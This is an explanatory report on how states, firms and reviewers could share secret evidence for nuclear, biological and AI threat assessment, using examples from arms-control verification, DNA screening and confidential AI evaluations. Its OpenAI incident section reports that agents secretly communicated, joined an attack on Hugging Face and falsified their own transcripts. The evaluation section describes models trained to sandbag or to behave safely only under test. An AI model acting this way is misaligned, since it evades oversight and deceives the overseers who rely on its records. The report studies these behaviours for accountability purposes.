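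Threat assessors would need to know all this before using the flags as evidence. If a company told a combined body that it had recorded 10,000 nuclear flags in a month, the number of people seeking a weapon might be closer to 100, or to zero. Mistaken flags would also increase during an international crisis, because more people would be discussing nuclear weapons. That is when assessors would most want to know whether genuine attempts had increased.

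An outsider also has to trust that NNSA's list of indicators is complete. NNSA may have left out the most telling indicators because they would hint at classified information, and the classifier might then let through a conversation that showed only an omitted sign. The test could not have revealed this gap because its prompts were based on examples from the same agency. Companies that screen DNA orders against incomplete government lists have the same problem. NNSA, in turn, has to rely on Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs on conversations the agency does not see.

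It is also unclear how much harm the classifier prevents. *Anthropic Has a Plan* includes the sceptical argument that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. This is a fair point about states, which have laboratories and can work for decades. It is less reassuring about small groups, although they would still need nuclear material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

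### A Science paper with its data held back

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. In computer simulations, they found that AI protein-design tools could alter dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that DNA suppliers' screening software did not recognise them. Nobody had shown that the altered proteins would still be harmful.

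The researchers handled the discovery the way security experts handle an unpatched software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months and helped suppliers improve their software. They published only after companies had widely adopted the improvements. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025.

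This order of events was possible because a fix existed and the people who needed it were easy to find. Even so, the paper's methods and data could help someone look for new gaps. The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that people could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to limit what an attacker could learn.

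The H5N1 reviewers had wanted to give sensitive details only to legitimate researchers but had no system for doing it. The Microsoft researchers set one up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

The scheme sorts the material into tiers by hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data in the middle and the most critical software at the top. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant and the project are legitimate. If it approves, the researcher signs an agreement suited to the material that includes a promise not to disclose it.

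The researchers also made provisions for releasing material when the risk subsides, and for passing the files to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after them. An endowment pays for storage and administration. As far as Microsoft knows, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to deal with an information hazard.

Much of this would suit a combined body. Microsoft's list of details for applicants does not include nationality, whereas American classification rules depend heavily on it. A scientist whose nationality would always rule out American clearance could at least apply. But only a contract would protect the data once the scientist had it.

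Owners can control a model or dataset more easily if users never receive a copy. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiered access to AI models used in biology, partly because it provides a basis for overseeing how people use them. An owner who runs a model on their own computers can see each request and stop a suspicious user. But once an approved researcher has downloaded a dataset, the owner may never learn what happened to it.

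The botulinum case supports those who favoured full transparency. IBBIS's scheme at least lets any qualified critic apply to test a claim. However, a critic who found an error in the restricted data might be unable to publish the evidence without breaking the agreement. Other scientists would then have to choose between two claims they could not check.

IBBIS also has ties to the researchers whose data it holds. It is listed among the affiliations on a follow-up paper by the same group, and its endowment came from them. The expert committee provides some independence, and there is no sign that it has refused anyone unfairly. A combined body would still do better to choose a custodian with no stake in the findings, especially if the findings concerned a company paying for the storage.

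The case for withholding the data depends on how dangerous it is. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) ran laboratory tests on harmless proteins and concluded that current design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. They also found that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money. So the original discovery was probably less useful to an attacker than it first appeared.

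However, the design tools are improving. The follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), predicts that today's screening methods will become less effective as the tools improve. The provision for releasing data when the risk subsides may therefore be of little use for some time. The restricted files could even become more dangerous, as better tools make it easier to turn a design into a working protein.

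In the follow-up, the researchers tested whether four improved screening tools could recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. Anyone can read those results and the method for calculating them, but the supporting data is available only through IBBIS.

The public version identifies the tools only by number, so a DNA supplier choosing between them cannot tell from the paper which ones performed poorly. But Wittmann and colleagues regard the uneven performance as a risk for such suppliers. Naming the tools would help an attacker find the weaker ones and embarrass the firms that sell them. Readers have to trust that the restricted data supports the scores and that someone has told the customers who most need to know.

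### Three outsiders in OpenAI's records

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved during that month's attack on Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies ways to keep AI systems under control. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

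Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in detail. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The reviewers read from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote before acting. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

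The outside reviewers would have published a much weaker account if they had stopped after the first visit, as planned. By the end of that visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. On the second visit, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers could find the transcripts for only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set of transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

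OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The reviewers repeated the test with a new random sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and believed they had found the source of six more. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, usually in small experiments.

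An assessor could use the same test whenever an owner selects the evidence. The assessor needs two sets of records that should match, but doesn't need to see everything the owner has. The test works only if the set being sampled is reasonably complete. For that, METR had to rely largely on OpenAI's estimate that the messages covered at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same software.

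OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its repairs would be effective, how far the break-in had gone, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI reported that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

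These limits made the work manageable in six days, and the reviewers explained them clearly. But someone judging the likelihood of another attack would want several of the excluded questions answered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The reviewers at OpenAI could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

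### Who controlled the redactions

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the review, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI commented on four drafts, and both organizations published their reports on 26 August. METR did not see OpenAI's report before then and did not try to verify its claims.

OpenAI mostly justified its redactions as protection for intellectual property. It removed some figures, some information about how the main model was trained and used, and parts of the reviewers' methods. It also allowed the reviewers to quote only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred. They paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can tell a model's words from a summary.

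The reviewers state at the front of their report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't tell from an ordinary redaction whether it hides a trivial detail or the main finding. Here, someone outside the company had read the missing passages and could tell them whether the passages mattered. A combined body could require the same kind of statement from its own reviewers for any annex that most members may not read.

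The value of such a statement depends on the reviewers' independence. To its credit, METR admits it considered that other companies might not invite outsiders in if this review went badly for OpenAI. It says this influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The report's tone and emphasis may therefore be gentler than they would have been if METR could have compelled OpenAI to cooperate.

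Readers also have to accept some facts on OpenAI's word. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when it replaced the software the agents were using and erased their earlier messages. METR saw one transcript from before the replacement. Its report generally distinguishes what the reviewers checked from what OpenAI told them, so readers can decide how much to believe.

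The most unusual problem was that the reviewers depended on AI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the three reviewers could not have read them all. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples of its work by hand. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule that out.

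Using a competitor's model would have replaced that conflict with a commercial one, because OpenAI would have had to let a rival's product process its unredacted records. An openly available model running on OpenAI's computers might have avoided both conflicts, if any such model was good enough. The reviewers' speed also depended on OpenAI, which eventually let them process ten times as much text per minute as it had at first.

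Even with these restrictions, the outside report was in some respects more informative to the public than the company's own. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticized the company's report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Without the reviewers, readers would probably have seen fewer than thirty passages.

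A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, thought OpenAI had received too much credit. The commenter objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents if companies would not agree to it voluntarily.

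METR was more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and praising OpenAI for sharing more data whenever the reviewers found gaps. The two views are compatible, since OpenAI shared its records generously but kept control over what others could publish about them. OpenAI could also have refused the later visits, which would have left the public with a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

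## Checking a claim without seeing the secret data

METR's reviewers had to read OpenAI's records before they could report on them. Engineers have worked on an alternative in which a machine examines the secret data and shows outsiders only an answer that the owner agreed beforehand to release. Nuclear inspectors tried this in the 1990s, and versions now exist for DNA orders and AI models.

### A yes or no about plutonium

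In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to study whether the agency could monitor plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Some of the plutonium was still in classified forms. The IAEA wanted to reach "credible and independent conclusions", but Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged both governments to keep weapon design information from the agency.

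Inspectors normally identify plutonium by the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off, but these readings would reveal classified facts about a weapon part. The experts therefore enclosed standard instruments in an information barrier, which measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three questions it had to answer:

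- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in plutonium made for weapons?
- Is there more plutonium than an agreed threshold? (The experts had not yet set one.)

The operator first calibrates the machine and tests it with a known neutron source, then places the container in a shielded chamber and presses a button. Simple computers without hard drives compare the readings with the thresholds. A one-way connection passes only "yes" or "no" to the display. The readings stay in memory that loses its contents without power, and a "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement.

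The inspector also needs a reason to believe the display. In the machine's open mode, she can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The measuring equipment receives no signal showing which mode is on, so it should behave the same way when it measures the secret objects.

American experts demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and a second one the following summer. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode and went away in open mode, where engineers could have diagnosed them. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host, the country that owns the plutonium, read error codes privately. They also warned that a machine that worked well on the unclassified samples might still make mistakes on the weapon material, which might be quite different.

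The Initiative ended in 2002, but scientists continued developing the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the Initiative's model agreement could still serve as a basis for new agreements.

### A match between two warheads

Three yes answers show that a container holds enough plutonium of the right kind, but the plutonium might not have come from a warhead. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a stronger test. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

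In the test, the host sends neutrons through a warhead to detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through where the warhead has more material, so the counts form a rough picture of its inside, and the inspector must not see that picture. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so each tube keeps a running total without electronics.

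Before the inspection, the host privately exposes each tube to enough neutrons to make up for what a genuine warhead would block. This is the preload. If *N* is the agreed total and *R* is the count that the genuine warhead would produce at a given position, the preload there is *N* − *R*. An inspected object that adds *X* bubbles brings the total to:

*N* − *R* + *X*

The total equals *N* at every position only if *X* equals *R* everywhere. Here is an example with an agreed total of 1,200 and otherwise invented counts:

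| Position | Preload | Added by a matching object | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Middle | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Right | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a matching object, the totals are the same as if nothing had stood in front of the detectors, so they reveal nothing about the warhead. The fake makes the middle total differ from its no-object value.

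Real totals vary because neutrons arrive at random. A count that averages 1,200 will typically be off by about √1,200, or 35. If the host has prepared the preloads accurately, this variation is the same size at every position, no matter how much of the 1,200 comes from the preload and how much from the object, so the noise doesn't reveal the warhead's shape either.

A dishonest host could prepare preloads to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to supply one set of detectors for each object, including a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. Suppose there are nine fakes, nine preloads made for fakes, one reference warhead and one honest preload. The honest preload lands on the reference warhead only one time in ten. Otherwise at least one object meets the wrong preload, and if the inspector misses such a mismatch 10 percent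 of the time, the host's chance of escaping is:

1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 19 percent

Two independent rounds would cut this to 3.6 percent. Cheating also endangers the host's own secrets, because a mismatch produces uneven totals that contain information about the objects.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. They used a row of seven detectors and repeated each test ten times, for a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The last column of the table gives the probability that a matching object would produce totals at least as uneven as those observed.

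| Object tested | Probability |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47 percent |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ in each |
| One aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 1.3 percent |

The test detected the large changes easily, but its ability to detect the substituted cube depends on the rule the parties choose. If they rejected any object with a probability below 5 percent, they would catch this fake but also reject one genuine warhead in 20. If they set the limit at 1 percent, the fake would pass. More neutrons or repeated tests would make such a fake easier to detect.

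Philippe and colleagues used no nuclear material, and they tested from one angle with neutrons of one energy. The method also depends on having a genuine reference warhead, because if the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass. They suggest taking the reference from a deployed weapon that the inspector picks. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which covers a different way of comparing warheads, treats how to get a genuine reference as an open question that can't be answered without classified knowledge of who has held a country's weapons.

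### A DNA order checked against a hidden list

A company that makes DNA needs to know whether an order contains a dangerous sequence. The customer may regard the sequence as a trade secret, and anyone who knew exactly what the screening system looked for could try to get round it. SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, compares the order with the list while both are scrambled. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe the exchange:

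1. Scientists and regulators cut controlled sequences into short pieces and remove any piece that also occurs in harmless DNA. They scramble the rest with a secret key, and a database stores only the scrambled versions.
2. When an order arrives, the DNA company's software cuts it into short pieces in the same way.
3. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to separate computers called keyservers, which apply the secret key.
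4. The software removes the random number and sends the scrambled pieces to the database.
5. The database looks for matches and sends back the result with a signed, dated certificate that the company screened the order.
6. If there is a match and the customer has no authorisation, the company refuses to make the DNA.

Ordinary multiplication can illustrate how the disguise works. Suppose the piece is the number 6, the company's random number is 7 and the key is 5. The company sends 6 × 7 = 42. The keyserver multiplies this by 5 and returns 210. The company divides by 7 to get 30, which is the piece multiplied by the key, but the keyserver received only 42. With numbers this simple the company could work out the key, so the real system uses operations that are much harder to reverse.

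The key is needed because the pieces are short. If anyone could scramble them without it, a computer could try every possible piece and work out what is on the list. The keyservers limit the number of requests for the same reason. In one possible arrangement, the key is divided among five keyservers and any three can scramble a piece, so a thief would have to break into three before the next key change.

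The keyservers' operators learn nothing about the sequence. The database's operator learns how long the sequence is, which listed pieces it matched and possibly whether other orders contained some of the same pieces. The DNA company still sees the whole order, because it has to make the DNA. Someone also has to compile the list, so the system reduces the number of people who know its contents but cannot bring that number to zero.

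Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers, and 0.85 percent of the sequences matched something on the list. In a preprint with the same title, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) reported that the system would have refused 0.41 percent, or roughly 600 of more than 150,000 sequences. Each was closely related to the listed hazard it matched, so the authors counted no random false alarms. Some of the customers may have had good reasons for their orders, and a laboratory can avoid a refusal by submitting a digital permit from its biosafety officer.

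Those figures do not measure how many dangerous orders the system misses. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, tested six screening tools, including SecureDNA, on 999 fragments, 499 of them from regulated organisms. Every tool caught at least 95 percent of those 499, and at least 97 percent of each tool's answers were correct overall. The researchers had tried to include only clear cases, but the tools still disagreed with some of NIST's labels, mostly because their developers defined a "sequence of concern" differently, which better cryptography would not have resolved.

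Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a weakness in how the system enforced the request limit that protects the hidden list. The developers fixed it in version 1.1.0. They told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for newly discovered hazards.

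### A secret test on a secret model

AI evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because developers could train their models on any questions they had seen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to hide its abilities on a particular test, or to behave safely only on that test. Developers, in turn, will not give evaluators their models' weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

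The two sides could give the model and the test to a third party they both trust, an option *TRUCE* (2024) describes alongside protected hardware. A combined body would have trouble finding anyone all its members trusted with both a leading model and a classified test.

The hardware version uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, and anyone can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

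1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test and on who will receive the result. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer.
2. Each checks that the signed fingerprint belongs to the software they expected.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each also sends the code needed to run them.
4. Each reviews the other's code. They may black out the parts that contain trade secrets, if the software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
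5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used a public model, GPT-2, and only five questions from a public biology set as stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions. The evaluation took less than two hours, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions.

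In the next pilot, both the model's weights and the test questions were real secrets. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outsiders had tested one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing the weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from a reserve set that no model had processed. The set came from MLCommons, which runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second private set on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

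The enclave used a single Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing required at under 5 percent, citing an earlier Nvidia article. They found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. They did not publish the model's scores.

In the test with AVERI, the model's answers left the enclave, not just a score. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand. This was reasonable for a safety test, because a program can easily misjudge whether an answer is harmful. In a nuclear test, however, the answers might be Restricted Data, which only cleared evaluators could grade.

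Google DeepMind said that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but according to the technical report, this depended partly on trusting Google. Its engineers found it too difficult to rewrite all the model's code using openly available parts, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran alongside its questions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google also ran the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues plan to improve the code and the checks.

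The largest models run on many chips, so testing one would require a cluster of protected machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip might not tell auditors enough about such a model. Trask and colleagues describe larger clusters as their next step. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep both sides' material private.

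An evaluator who cannot see the weights also has to know that they belong to the model the company sells, because the company could submit a safer model for testing and sell a different one. Reference warheads raise the same problem. The company could register a fingerprint of the weights when it releases the model, but this would work only if customers' requests ran on hardware that could show the same fingerprint.

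### Trusting the equipment and limiting the questions

In all these systems, someone has to trust equipment they did not make. Plutonium inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the machine, while the host fears that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it. Philippe and colleagues reduce this problem by avoiding electronics and letting the inspector take some of the detectors home to check. Nobody can examine a modern processor that thoroughly. The enclave's protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against a user, or if the maker's signing keys leak. The processor and AI chip in the Google pilot used technology from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, so a combined body's Chinese or Russian members might not want to put their secrets on such hardware.

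The parties also have to choose the question before they see the data. An inspector who notices something odd about a container cannot use the information barrier to investigate it. DNA screening has the same limitation. *Beyond sequence similarity* calls current systems "limited rule-out tests" for known dangerous sequences and their close variants, but a threat assessor often needs to find a danger that nobody has listed.

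Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if people ask enough questions. An inspector who could choose a new threshold for plutonium mass for each question could halve the range of possible masses each time. After ten questions, she would know the mass to within about a thousandth of the original range. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on one threshold for each stock of plutonium before inspections begin. Similarly, an AI developer that received a score for each new version of its model could keep the changes that raised the score and gradually fit the model to a test the developer had never seen.

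The warhead test can also leak information over many inspections. If the host bases every preload on the same slightly inaccurate measurement of the warhead, every result will contain the same error, and an inspector could find it by averaging the results. Philippe and colleagues say the host can make this error as small as it likes by taking more measurements.

A result also comes without an explanation. When the plutonium prototypes failed in secure mode, even their builders could not tell why. A low score for dangerous biology could mean that a model lacks the knowledge, refused to answer or concealed its knowledge. Reading the answers can help separate these possibilities, which is a good reason to release more than a score when the owners will allow it.

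### Which parts of a threat assessment fit

The data's owners have to approve the form of the answer as well as the equipment, because Denning's rule would otherwise restrict even a one-word answer. Before any inspection began, American and Russian officials would have had to accept that a "yes" from the information barrier was unclassified. A combined body could ask the owners to approve one question at a time, which should be easier than getting permission to read a whole file.

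| Part of the assessment | Could a machine check it? |
|---|---|
| Whether an object matches a declared warhead | Yes, given a trusted reference |
| Whether a DNA order contains a listed sequence | Yes, but not whether an unlisted sequence is dangerous |
| Whether a model passes a set score on a secret test | Yes, but not whether the test measures the right ability |
| Whether two agencies are watching the same person | Probably, by comparing scrambled names |
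| Whether an informant is reliable | No |
| What a group intends to do | No |

A machine could also combine secrets from two owners, which separate annexes could not do. In the invented two-step attack, the company held a figure of 40 percent for one step, and the biologists held the same figure for the other. An enclave could multiply them and release only the result, 16 percent. But the company could then divide 16 percent by its own 40 percent and recover the biologists' figure exactly. If the enclave reported only that the chance was above 10 percent, the company could infer only that the biologists' figure was above 25 percent.

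Intent is much harder to reduce to this kind of question. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could order the same DNA, and the screening system would give the same answer for both. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the risk depends on who is ordering and why, as well as on the sequence. DNA companies therefore check separately that a customer has a legitimate reason for ordering a flagged sequence, which *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* calls "legitimacy screening".

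Judging intent means weighing what people have said and done, and how much to trust whoever reported it. Two intelligence agencies could use a private comparison of their watch lists to learn that they both suspect the same person. If both got the name from the same unreliable informant, the match would make a weak suspicion look stronger, and they could discover the mistake only by telling each other where the name came from.

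## Ways to organise sharing among states and firms

A machine can answer a narrow question about secret data, but people still have to compare sources and judge intent. A combined body would therefore need rules on which people see which evidence. It could choose among at least four designs:

- an archive that holds nuclear, biological and AI material together, open to staff whom the institution has vetted;
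- separate nuclear, biological and AI compartments, with a small joint team that can read across them;
- a hub that receives only conclusions, while the owners keep the evidence;
- direct exchange between pairs of members, who all use the same reporting format.

Only direct exchange has much basis in a published proposal. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that government AI institutes keep their most sensitive information out of their international network but perhaps share it bilaterally with trusted allies. The common format is an addition to that proposal. The archive, the compartments and the hub are hypothetical, based on the practices of inspection agencies and intelligence services.

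The hypothetical report on an unreleased AI model shows how the designs differ. It has 46 possible readers. Only two of them may read the nuclear annex, which its owner needs 120 days to clear. Twenty-five may read the biological annex, which takes 30 days to clear, and five may read the company annex, which takes 10.

### One archive or three compartments

An archive would speed up analysis but do little for distribution. If it employed 30 analysts, they could read all three annexes as soon as the owners deposited them, and would soon notice that the model made two steps of an attack easier. But unless the owners gave up control over release, the merged report would still take 120 days and reach at most two members. The rest would receive whatever summary every owner would accept.

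Owners could also block sharing from the start by depositing nothing in the archive. Under current law, the United States could not give Restricted Data to an international institution, and the institution's own vetting would not replace a US security clearance. No law requires AI firms to contribute. The archive might therefore hold mainly biological research, much of which is already public.

Thurnherr warns that too much sharing can produce a research "monoculture", and that several institutes should examine some results independently. An archive would be especially prone to this problem, because if 40 governments relied on the same 30 analysts, one bad method could mislead all of them.

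With compartments, each annex goes out as soon as its owner clears it. A joint team of perhaps six people writes up findings that depend on more than one field. A finding based on the company and biological annexes could reach up to five members soon after day 30, even if the nuclear reviewers were still working or had refused clearance. Each owner can block only its own annex and any joint finding that draws on it.

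Choosing the six is difficult. If all of them must read the nuclear annex, they can come only from the two states on its list, and the institution's other members may not trust the result. Instead, two of the six could hold nuclear clearances and answer agreed questions from the other four. The four would learn only whether a test result mattered for nuclear weapons, but even that might be secret, so the two states would have to approve each form of answer beforehand.

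### A hub for conclusions, or direct exchange

A hub would share findings more widely, because each owner clears a short conclusion for every member and keeps the rest. If reviewers can clear a conclusion in a quarter of the time they need for an annex, the company's conclusion would arrive in about 3 days, the biologists' in 8 and the nuclear one in 30. All 46 members could read them, including the firm that built the model.

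Conclusions can be vague and still useful. Say the firm reports that, with the model's help, a group has a 30 to 50 percent chance of completing one step of an attack, and the biologists report the same range for the other step. If the steps are independent, the hub can multiply the ranges:

0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent

Without the model, the group's chance was 1 percent. Members would learn, without seeing any test results, that the danger had grown at least ninefold.

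Members would also have no way to check a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists wants government agencies to be able to evaluate claims about AI without depending entirely on companies' assurances, and a hub would depend on governments' assurances as well. The IAEA was able to expose the forged papers on uranium from Niger only because it had them. A hub could at least require each owner to state who had checked the evidence, how many independent sources there were and how confident the owner was. But it could not make an owner send a conclusion, and members might wrongly assume that no warning meant no threat.

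Direct exchange needs no central staff and leaves no central file to steal. Within 10 days, the firm could give its data to the four governments it has agreements with, and nobody else could stop it. But the other 36 governments would learn nothing from the firm and might not know the data existed. The number of agreements needed also grows quickly with membership. Because *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the 25 readers of the biological annex would need 300 agreements to exchange freely, and all 46 members would need 1,035.

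A common format would make each agreement easier to write and the reports easier to compare. Each report could include what happened, how the sender knows, how confident the sender is and what the recipient may do with the information. A field for the original source would help two governments see that they had relied on the same informant, unless either considered the informant too sensitive to identify even by a code.

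### How likely is a leak?

If each of the 46 readers has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁶ ≈ 37 percent

The table applies the same invented rate to each design.

| Design | Who learns what | Earliest delivery to members | Who can block | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 30 analysts read everything, and at most two members read the full report | 120 days | Any owner | 26 percent among the analysts, who hold everything |
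| Compartments | 2, 25 and 5 members read one annex each, and a team of six reads across them | 10, 30 and 120 days | Each owner, for its own material and joint findings that use it | 2, 22 and 5 percent for the annexes, 6 percent for the joint team |
| Hub | All 46 read the conclusions | About 3, 8 and 30 days | Each owner, by sending nothing | 37 percent, but only of conclusions |
| Direct exchange | Four governments get the firm's data, and others depend on their own agreements | 10 days for the firm's data | The sender | 5 percent for the firm's data |

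The hub is the most likely to leak but may do the least harm. If leaking the whole archive did 100 units of damage and leaking a conclusion did 5, the expected damage would be 26 units from the archive's analysts, about 6 from the joint team and about 2 from the hub. The joint team's figure excludes leaks of single annexes.

Many people within a member state may also read the report, so 1 percent may be far too low for a government that circulates it to several ministries. If the hub sent out ten such reports in a year, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 99 percent. The hub's staff would be safer writing each conclusion as if it were going to be published.

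### What agencies, firms and governments have shared so far

The closest thing to a joint team is the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the US government that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. When it began in November 2024, its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, so it combined nuclear, biological and cyber knowledge. NIST says government evaluators can join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. There is no public count of how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations they joined, and their conclusions apparently aren't public either.

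The taskforce avoids most of a combined body's legal problems because everyone on it works for one government, but it does not avoid rivalry between offices. Hindustan Times reported that a White House national security memorandum in June named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out CAISI. The separate AI task force that Trump created in October does not include CISA, the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with the companies that run that infrastructure without CISA. An international joint team could have the same trouble if it found a danger but had no link to the hospital or power company that needed to act.

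The government has shared some testing methods through a company. On 28 October the AI firm Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risk models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The renamed unit's own research was still unpublished in early November, so outsiders had the new test but not the government's findings about particular models.

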